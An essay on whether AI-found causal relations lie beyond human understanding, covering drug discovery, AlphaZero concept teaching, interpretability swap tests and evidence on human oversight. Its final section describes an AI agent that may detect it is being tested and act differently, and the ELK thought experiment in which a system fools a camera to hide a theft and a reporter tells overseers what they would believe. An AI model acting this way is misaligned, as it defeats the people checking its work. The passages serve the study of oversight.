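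Dillon (2025), in *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, a McMaster University news release about the antibiotic enterololin, says that the researchers used a new type of AI to predict "exactly how the drug works". But according to the paper, as quoted by ContagionLive (2025), the team first searched the literature for antibacterial molecules with similar structures. This led them to suspect that enterololin blocks LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps bacteria move lipoproteins (proteins with fats attached) to their outer membrane. They then refined this hypothesis with DiffDock-L, a program that predicts how a molecule fits onto a protein, by exploring how enterololin might bind to LolCDE.

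MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes the laboratory tests that followed. If enterololin works by blocking LolCDE, bacteria that evolve resistance should tend to have mutations in the genes for LolCDE, and they did. The researchers also measured which genes the bacteria switched on or off in response to the drug, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make the bacteria produce less of the target. Both tests pointed to lipoprotein transport. The CRISPR test is better causal evidence than a prediction that the molecule fits, because it intervenes on the proposed mechanism.

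The antibiotic halicin is a clearer case of a machine result that came before its explanation. Jonathan Stokes, who later led the work on enterololin, and his colleagues reported it in 2020. They trained a neural network on laboratory results showing which of more than 2,000 molecules stopped *E. coli* from growing, then used it to rank thousands of other compounds. Halicin, originally a candidate diabetes drug, scored well although it did not resemble existing antibiotics. It killed several kinds of bacteria and worked against infections in mice. The team then found evidence that it disrupts the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy.

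The network correctly predicted the result of an intervention, adding halicin to bacteria, before anyone could explain that result. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the training data also came from interventions, in which someone added each molecule to a culture and measured the growth. The later work explained how halicin kills bacteria but not how the network recognised that it would.

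### Metformin

Doctors have often used drugs for decades without knowing how they worked. Metformin, now a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, came into use in France in 1957. Doctors could see that it lowered blood sugar. In 1998 a large randomized British trial of overweight patients reported fewer diabetes-related deaths among those on metformin than among those who mainly received dietary advice.

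Around 2000, two research groups reported that metformin interferes with mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food. Many researchers then came to think it works by activating AMPK, an enzyme that responds when a cell is short of energy. But in 2010 other researchers found that metformin still lowered blood sugar in mice whose livers lacked AMPK. Scientists still debate how much each of several mechanisms contributes, and how much of the effect begins in the gut instead of the liver.

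For more than forty years, doctors knew that metformin worked but not how. Researchers have since worked out parts of the mechanism, so the long delay did not show that it was beyond human grasp. If a machine found a drug whose effect nobody could explain for a decade, that would be no stranger than the history of metformin. Whether doctors need to know the mechanism to use such a drug responsibly is a separate question.

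### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* claimed that Claude, the company's AI model, had found a new system involving a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and picked out 20 for closer study.

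One AI agent noticed a series of repeated stretches of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unfamiliar protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend against viruses and scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic calls the new system ART. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that session records show the agent finding the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Standard programs sort sequences by features that people specified beforehand, so they can miss unusual features that nobody thought to include.

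People did the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team first checked data from a 2022 experiment in which a virus infected bacteria, and found that the repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. The team then intervened by putting the repeats into *E. coli* and again found small RNAs, which confirmed that the repeats produce RNA. But the team has not shown that the supposed reverse transcriptase works as an enzyme or that it uses these RNAs. Anthropic says the system's function is unknown, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary".

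There is also a dispute about who found it first. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, describes the objection of a University of Copenhagen scientist who said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same report, identifies him as the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre. Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's team used. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

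Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. The session records cannot show whether Claude had learned about the repeats in training, because a model that had might still examine the DNA before reporting them. Claude's result depended on a human one if Mestre's suspicion is correct. If Anthropic is correct but Mestre's group did find the system earlier, people and a machine found it independently. Neither possibility is evidence that the repeats were beyond human grasp.

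### What each case leaves unexplained

| Case | What the system found | Test | What people could not explain | What they have explained since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio chips | Layouts that produce a chosen signal response | Demonstrations in complete circuits | Why a particular layout works so well | The laws were already known, but a layout may have no short explanation |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | About 50 designs more sensitive than Voyager | Simulation only | Why unfamiliar arrangements did better | How several of the best designs work |
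| Dusty plasma | Forces between particles, including unexpected patterns in charge and screening length | New stretches of recording and two ways of finding mass | The exact law of force | Wakes of ions explain the one-sided forces, as physicists already knew |
| Enterololin | A likely fit between the drug and LolCDE | Resistant bacteria, gene activity and CRISPR | How the drug stops bacteria | It disrupts lipoprotein transport |
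| ART | Repeated DNA beside two genes | Small RNAs produced in *E. coli* | What the system does | Its function is still unknown |

The chips and detectors apply known laws, and the plasma results are new relations expressed in familiar terms. Enterololin briefly had a confirmed effect but no known mechanism, as metformin did for much longer. ART hasn't reached that stage yet, because the production of RNA from DNA is ordinary biology and nobody has confirmed that the system as a whole has any particular effect.

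None of these cases shows a causal relation beyond human grasp. The chips come closest, but only if grasping a layout means having a short explanation of it. The known laws guarantee that there is a calculation of how a signal passes through every patch of metal, but they don't guarantee that anyone can shorten it. A person with unlimited time could follow the full calculation, and if that counts as understanding, the layout is within human grasp, though the work would be very tedious. But if understanding requires seeing which few features matter, some layouts may be impossible for any person to understand, because no small set of features determines how they work.

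### Published successes are a selected sample

Researchers publish the results that worked. Urania kept the designs that beat Voyager, and the Princeton program's faulty layouts do not become chips. Perfil reports that Claude's agents identified about 3,500 candidate systems before narrowing them to about 20, and Anthropic announced one. These published cases cannot show how often an unexplained machine result is correct.

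Selection may also hide the most relevant results. Krenn and colleagues could present their detectors as a contribution to physics partly because they could explain some of them. Researchers might discard a design that nobody could explain and nobody could afford to build, because it would look much like a simulation error. Journalists have the opposite incentive, since a mysterious machine makes a better story. The lack of a published case is therefore only weak evidence that machines have found no causal relations beyond human grasp. Better evidence would come from researchers who recorded a program's predictions in advance, tested a random selection and published every result, including correct predictions they could not explain.

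## Attempts to bring what a model has found within human understanding

When a program makes correct predictions that nobody can explain, researchers can study the program itself. They can record every number it computes, alter any of them and run it again as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a patient. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn this way and whether they need to.

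### Opacity and link uncertainty

Paul Humphreys argued in *Extending Ourselves* (2004) that computers had taken science beyond what people can do unaided. In "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" (2009), he called a process opaque to a person who does not know everything relevant to judging its results, and essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of it. He thought many computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans because a single run has too many steps for anyone to check. If a network performs a trillion multiplications to produce an answer, a person checking one per second would need about 32,000 years to check them all.

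Humphreys is right that nobody can check every step. A process can be essentially opaque in his sense even if a person with unlimited time could follow it, because human lives are short by nature. Whether it is opaque also depends on which steps matter. People can understand a gas's pressure from the gas law without tracing its molecules. The number of multiplications in a network does not show whether the network has a similar summary.

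In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022), Emily Sullivan denies that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding. A programmer can use a ready-made factorial function without knowing how it works inside. Sullivan thinks understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Stefan Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, quotes her as requiring "scientific and empirical evidence" for this link. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so Sullivan thinks a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding. She contrasts it with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. That network's accuracy explained nothing because there was little independent evidence of a link.

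Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that this is true only if "understanding" means something quite weak. They argued that to explain why a phenomenon occurs, we also need to understand the model. Buijsman agrees.

The earlier asthma case supports Sullivan, because the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was easy to read but a bad guide to treatment. The halicin case counts against Sullivan's view, because laboratory tests gave excellent evidence for the link, but the researchers still had to find out by other means how the antibiotic works. Good evidence of a link can show that a model has found something, but people still have to work out what it is.

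### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The rules of chess fix what every move does, so any difficulty in understanding a strong program's choices must come from something other than doubt about cause and effect. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many concepts used by human players can be read from the program's activations, although it never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack.

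The researchers first compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. They fed the positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in, as a rough measure of how many concepts were present. In two of the later layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more directions than those from the human games, even though the board positions varied in fewer. The researchers searched for new concepts in those layers.

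Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The team compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rated lower, and looked for a list of weights *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for those along a worse one, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 5 on the better line and 1, 3 and 5 on the worse one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give 2 against 1, so they satisfy the condition and pick out whatever the first neuron responds to. Many other weights would satisfy it too. The team therefore preferred lists in which most weights were zero, and added more comparisons, with worse lines that branched off later in the game.

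The team kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Another program that lacked the concept had to improve faster after training on examples of it, and the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The team collected chess positions that illustrated each concept. In one, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook to press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to the first rank and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

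Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each first attempted a set of puzzles without help. They then worked through a second set, seeing AlphaZero's moves after each attempt, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In the earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

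Each set had only 12 to 16 puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per set for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, whose gain would then be a single puzzle. If so, the four together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent of one another, luck would produce so large a difference only a few times in a hundred. But the last set may have been easier, or the players may have warmed up. A comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles would have helped to rule out these explanations, but Schut and colleagues describe none. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so it does not show whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. In the 2025 paper, Schut and colleagues cautiously write that the results "suggest an improvement".

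The grandmasters learned from examples rather than definitions. Schut and colleagues find the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and describe the one in the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board. The players' comments suggested that they understood the plans. They may have grasped the concepts as a native speaker grasps grammar, using them correctly before anyone has stated the rule.

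The team also kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples, which excluded the ones most likely to be beyond human grasp. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the network's activations, and accept that this may miss some concepts. The experiment is modest evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero had learned and they had not, but how large a share is unknown.

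### Swapping states between two inputs

The grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves without learning how the network arrives at them. To explain how a network works, researchers often propose a small causal model of its internal steps and test whether the network follows it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides a theory for such tests and compares networks to the weather or an economy, which also consist of huge numbers of small, tightly connected variables. As in the cholesterol example, the test is whether a coarse model predicts the same results of interventions as the detailed one.

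Buijsman describes a test that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues ran in 2023 on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They instructed it to answer "yes" if a price fell between two limits and "no" otherwise. Suppose the limits are $2 and $5. One possible causal model has two internal variables, one for each limit:

| Price | At least $2? | At most $5? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | No | Yes | No |
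| $3.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $8 | Yes | No | No |

To test the proposed model, researchers run the network on $1 and record the activations that they think represent "at most $5". They then run it on $8 and, partway through, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If the proposed model is right, both variables now have the value "yes", so the network should answer "yes", even though it normally answers "no" to either price.

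A rival model might have a single variable for whether the price is within the limits. That variable is "no" for both prices, so swapping it should change nothing. The same pair of prices can therefore be evidence for one model and against the other. Researchers repeat the procedure with many pairs. The proposed model's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose results it predicts correctly.

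According to Buijsman, Wu's team found models with at most two internal variables that captured Alpaca's behaviour in 85% of test cases and also worked for other price limits. This is impressive for such small models of a large network, though Alpaca must have worked differently in the other 15% of cases.

### When incompatible explanations all pass

More than one model may pass every swap test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (AND). Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether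 only the second is, and accept either.

The team tested two such procedures with swaps. They found 159 ways of matching the procedures to the network's neurons that correctly predicted the result of every swap, including at least one for each procedure. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

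A single neuron can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, ½ when one is, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above ¼ as "yes", and AND if we raise the threshold to ¾, and both readings fit everything it does.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 when the team started from procedures, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from parts of the network. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, so large models that do many things may be less ambiguous than these small networks. But the last few layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 parts that could each do those layers' work alone.

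Some of the conflict is probably only apparent. The neuron in the example counts inputs, and OR and AND are two coarse summaries of the count. A network may also contain several parts that could each perform the task on its own. Even so, a researcher who found only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect there were others.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identify a more basic problem. A variable such as "at most $5" is usually spread over many neurons, so before researchers can swap it they need a translation between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed model. A program normally searches for a translation that makes the swaps have the effects the proposed model predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that performs a task can be matched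 perfectly to any procedure for that task, much as someone who writes a codebook after seeing a text can decode the text into any message. The proof assumes, chiefly, that no layer loses information about the input.

Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with words like "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed procedure had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible enough translation, the procedure matched language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation.

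The results were more sensible when Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which amount to rotating the activations. The procedure then did not fit the random models, and its fit to the largest model improved as that model learned the task, becoming nearly perfect by the end of training. One reply to the theorem is therefore to insist on simple translations. Most researchers already do this, and the AlphaZero study made a similar assumption. But networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, which a simple translation would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

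Another reply is that the perfect translation in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting. It requires complete knowledge of the network, and nothing guarantees that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is a fair point about the theorem but less convincing about the experiments, because the team scored the translations on examples they had not used to find them. Sentences of a quite different kind would be a harder test.

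A third reply is pragmatic. When critics argued in 2023 that swaps can activate pathways a network does not normally use, Wu and colleagues answered that their explanations still predicted the network's behaviour and let people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate if researchers say what the explanation is for. They also mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The existence of two formulations is not taken as evidence that humans cannot understand mechanics.

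The comparison with mechanics works only if the rival explanations agree about every possible test. Two explanations of a network may agree on every swap anyone has tried but disagree about an unusual input. At least one of them is then wrong, and researchers can find out which by trying that input, but only if they have thought of both explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which procedures to test, so a swap test is of little help when a network has found something nobody has imagined. Schut's method can find a concept nobody has proposed, but it produces a list of weights and some examples, and people have to supply the explanation.

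### From the model to the world

An explanation can describe a network accurately and still be wrong about the world. Buijsman thinks scientists are more likely to get causal explanations from machine learning programs built for that purpose than from ordinary predictive ones.

Some purpose-built programs try to learn the causal graph from data, but their results are unreliable, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. In 100 runs, one method that Buijsman reviews found a particular true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It also included a particular false arrow 95 times.

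Programs do better at estimating the strength of an effect when people supply the graph. A technique called double machine learning uses the confounders to predict who gets the treatment and who recovers, then compares how far the actual results differ from each prediction. In the invented treatment example from the first section, 80% of severe patients got the treatment, and 46% of all severe patients recovered. A treated severe patient is 0.2 above the predicted treatment rate, and an untreated one is 0.8 below it. Their recovery rates, 50% and 30%, are 0.04 above and 0.16 below the average for severe patients. Each difference in recovery is a fifth of the corresponding difference in treatment. The same holds for mild patients, so the method correctly estimates the effect as 20 percentage points. This is easy to do by hand with only one confounder, but neural networks become useful when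 there are hundreds with complicated effects.

Ordinary predictive networks lack this correction. Researchers can extract equations from them with swap tests, but the equations will contain whatever mistakes the networks have learned. Buijsman points out that equations extracted from the pneumonia network would still make asthma look protective. He also cites a climate network that violated conservation of energy, and equations extracted from it would violate it too.

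He therefore treats extracted equations as candidate explanations that scientists must test by intervening, as they did with the proposed mechanism of enterololin. Even wrong equations can be useful if they suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have tried.

### The legibility problem

These methods assume that people will have the time and the concepts to interpret what machines find. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI in science, predicts that people often will not. It argues that AI systems will express some discoveries in concepts that do not correspond to ours, and in forms suited to other AI systems. Useful results could then be lost among large amounts of output that no human institution can interpret or use. Antikythera, a research programme on the philosophy of computation, uses the term "AI epistemic overhang" for a similar gap between what AI can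 discover and what human science can absorb.

The essay uses chess as its model. For some years after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, people working with computers could still beat people or computers working alone, and two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament that way in 2005. The essay says that a human partner added nothing once AlphaZero appeared. It predicts that human partners will stop adding anything in science too, and that this will happen faster once AI systems form their own research communities. It also draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions replace the concepts scientists had used to state their problems. Scientists have usually taken a generation or more to adapt to such changes, and machines might produce them every few months.

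AlphaZero is a less clear example than the essay suggests. It developed many human chess concepts, presumably because they are useful for winning. It had no intrinsic reason to use our categories, which the essay says will also be true of AI scientists. Part of what was new in its play also turned out to be teachable. The essay itself reports that grandmasters who study with chess programs are stronger than any earlier generation.

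Chess, however, is an easy case for translation. Its rules are fixed, programs and people use the same board and pieces, and Schut's team taught some of the best players alive. An AI system that studies cells could choose its own variables, and biologists may not be as close to understanding it as those grandmasters were to understanding AlphaZero. Even in chess, the team had to search for concepts, filter them and build puzzles to teach a handful of ideas to four people. If machines produced thousands of discoveries a week, people could fall far behind even if they were able to understand each one.

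The essay also claims that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Its own example of metformin counts against this, since doctors prescribed the drug for decades without knowing how it worked. They did need to know what it was, whom to give it to and what it would do to a patient's blood sugar. To use a discovery, people must understand it well enough to carry out the intervention and recognise the result, but they don't need to understand the mechanism. Whether a law should demand more is a separate question.

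Asimov Press proposes two remedies, public stores for AI-generated findings and systems that explain discoveries instead of making them. Both seem useful even if the prediction is exaggerated. But an explaining system could produce a clear and plausible account that is wrong, and Méloux's results show how many wrong accounts can fit a very small network. People would need to check the system's explanations against interventions that were not used to produce them.

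### What a failure to explain can show

An attempt to explain a model's success can fail for reasons other than the limits of human understanding. The researchers may have looked only for linear concepts when the network stores the relevant one in another way. They may not have thought of the right procedure to test. The teaching may have been too short, or the pupils badly chosen. The network may also have found nothing worth explaining. Someone trying to extract medical knowledge from the COVID detectors, for example, would have struggled because the detectors relied partly on the letters on the X-rays.

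It makes sense to test a model's predictions about interventions before spending years trying to explain the relation behind them. If the predictions pass and several different methods then fail to explain the relation, that failure is more informative than it would have been without the tests, though it still does not show that humans cannot grasp the relation.

Better evidence of a limit would come from measuring how many of a program's successful predictions a short explanation can reproduce. Suppose the best explanation with five variables reproduces 60% of them, the best with 50 reproduces 65%, and the best with 5,000 reproduces 90%. The relation would then seem to depend on thousands of small contributions, too many for a person to keep in mind. The radio chips in the previous section may be like this.

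Even this result would hold only for the variables the researchers used, because a long explanation can become short when someone finds a better variable. Astronomers before Kepler needed complicated combinations of circles to predict the positions of the planets, and adding more circles would never have revealed that an ellipse could replace them. Mathematics cannot rule out such a discovery in general. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that, above a certain level of complexity, a consistent set of axioms cannot prove that a given string of digits has no shorter description. His theorem concerns exact descriptions, but a scientific explanation can be approximate, which leaves even more room for a short one that nobody has found.

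## Evidence on human oversight when the reasons cannot be followed

Doctors and engineers often have to decide whether to act on a program's advice before anyone has explained it. A doctor who does not understand the causal relation behind a program's recommended dose can still compare the dose with what other doctors prescribe, look up how the program did in trials, test the patient's blood afterwards, and stop the treatment if he gets worse. But these checks work only if harm shows up in something she can measure, and early enough for her to act.

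### Treatments proven by trial

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on decisions doctors cannot fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear a load because they know the relevant causes almost completely. London thinks it is a mistake to hold doctors, who lack such knowledge, or their programs to the same standard. He adds that an experienced doctor's judgement about a particular patient is often as opaque as a neural network.

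London also points out that treatments with plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene early because people at high risk of lung cancer were getting the disease, and dying, more often with the supplement than without it. He therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

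The comparison with drugs is incomplete because a drug trial tests an intervention, whereas a program's accuracy on stored records shows only that it has found a predictive pattern. London accepts this and wants regulators to approve a program for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, after trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure patients' outcomes. By the same reasoning, he does not consider the pneumonia network described earlier biased, as long as nobody uses it to decide who can do without intensive care. But doctors recognised the danger of that use only because a simpler model had a rule they could read.

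Other philosophers reply that patients benefit from a program only if doctors interpret its output correctly and patients accept the advice. So a less accurate program that doctors understand might save more lives than a more accurate one that they misuse or ignore. These philosophers say the "lethal prejudice" may be the preference for accurate black boxes. A trial could settle the question for a given program, because its results would reflect the doctors' mistakes as well as the program's.

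A harder objection for London to answer is that nobody can foresee where a result will stop holding without knowing the mechanism behind it. Metformin leaves the body through the kidneys, so doctors can predict that it will build up in a patient whose kidneys are failing, even if no trial included such patients. They knew this well before anyone understood much about how metformin lowers blood sugar. A small piece of causal knowledge can therefore show the limits of a treatment even when its main effect is unexplained.

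### Three thousand cases without a failure

Suppose that a dosing program handles 3,000 trial cases without a harmful error. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − *p*)^3000

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.000998, or just under 1 in 1,000. At any higher failure rate, a clean run of 3,000 would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that a program fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about 3 million cases without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

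A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be excellent for one doctor's patients, but at that rate a program that made 100,000 recommendations a day would make 100 harmful errors daily.

The limit also holds only for cases like those in the trial. Suppose the program harms half of patients with a rare kidney disorder and nobody else, and that 1 in 10,000 people in the trial's population have the disorder. A trial of 3,000 people would have a 74% chance of including none of them. Its conclusion would be correct for that population, since the program would harm only 1 in 20,000 people. But in a specialist clinic where a fifth of the patients had the disorder, the program would harm 10% of them, a hundred times the limit. A much larger trial would eventually reveal the problem, but a doctor who knew that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys would suspect it before treating anyone.

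The calculation also assumes that the program behaves in use as it did in the trial. Unlike a drug, an AI agent may be able to detect that it is in a trial, in which case a clean record could be very weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

### People as overseers

Hospitals and regulators often rely on a person to catch the failures that trials miss. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered review that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well the two did together.

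On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If the better of the two scored 70 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of −0.23 would put the combination at about 67.7. This loss is modest, and the combination usually still did better than people working alone.

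The result depended heavily on which partner was better. In Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a designer draws attention to an experiment on spotting fake reviews, where people made the final decision although the AI system was more accurate. Vaccaro's team contrast it with one on identifying birds in photographs:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
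| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A made-up breakdown of the first row shows how a careful person can lower a program's accuracy. Suppose the program judges 73 of 100 reviews correctly, and the person overrides it on 20 of the 100 reviews, including 8 that it got wrong. She corrects those 8 and spoils the other 12, which leaves 69 correct. She was better than chance at noticing the program's mistakes, since it was wrong in 40% of the cases she overrode and only 27% overall. But when there are two possible answers, overriding raises accuracy only if the program is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

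Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people an explanation of the program's answer, or its degree of confidence, made no significant difference on average. This counts against the hope that explanations will make people good overseers. However, the experiments measured average accuracy on short tasks, and an overseer's main job may be to prevent rare disasters. An overseer who made a few ordinary answers worse could still be worth having if she stopped an error that would have killed a patient.

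In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Part of that gap may be because the researchers were skilled at writing prompts for the model, while the doctors had to write their own.

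People who oversee an AI may also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced an AI aid, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the aid, they found them in 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could account for some of the drop.

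### The guarded diamond

An attentive and skilled overseer can still fail if everything she can observe looks normal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, examines this problem through an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI system operates the building's many locks and other devices. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they would like.

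Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people must judge them by the video alone. They would approve if the system let a thief take the diamond and made the camera show a picture of it.

To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it must contain information about the theft. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get such information out. People would need only a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", a question that uses only familiar concepts. They would not need to understand how the thief fooled the camera.

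An obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions about situations simple enough for people to know what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in the building, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

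| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes |
| Theft that people can see | No | No |
| Theft hidden by tampering that people cannot detect | No | Yes |

The training examples can come only from the first two rows, because people would label the third row wrongly. Both reporters get all of these examples right, so their loss is the same and adding more examples of the same kind does not help. If people sometimes mislabel an example, training favours the human simulator because it copies their mistakes. Like the shortcuts that the COVID detectors learned, the human simulator works until conditions change.

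Christiano and colleagues then look for better training examples. One person could plan a theft designed to fool the others and then supply the correct label. Training on such examples would penalise a reporter that imitated an ordinary viewer, but not one that reasoned as well as anybody could with human concepts. They imagine a system that would fool this second reporter by corrupting the camera's memory, exploiting a property of transistors based on physics that no human understands. The reporter would find nothing wrong and say that the diamond was safe.

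In this case, the system makes a diamond go missing by using a causal relation that nobody understands. Anyone could understand that the diamond is missing, so the overseers lack only a reliable way to connect the causal relation to that outcome.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues accept that this could work but think it might take far more computing than training the predictor did. They compare it to protein folding, where a program that explained why each protein folds as it does could well take much more computing to train than one that only predicted the shapes. People could instead adopt the machine's model of the world as their own. But that model might have no variable that corresponds to a diamond, and then people would not know how to use it to answer questions about one. Recovering a world model from an agent's choices, as in the theorems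 described earlier, would have the same problem.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, discusses a different idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on camera. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other, the human simulator must still give the same answers in both, so this reward would penalise it. However, a reporter's answers can differ between the two worlds without being true in either.

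The diamond problem is a thought experiment with an unusually strict standard. One possible case in which a method fails, however unlikely, is enough to reject it. The argument therefore shows that training on easy questions does not guarantee honest answers to hard ones. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks would turn into human simulators. Researchers who instead look inside a network for the answer face the earlier finding that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

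### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Another capable system might help people oversee a system that knows more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks one. Proponents hope that a false answer has a weak point, which the opponent will find and show to the judge.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges were not allowed to read. The debaters had read them and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

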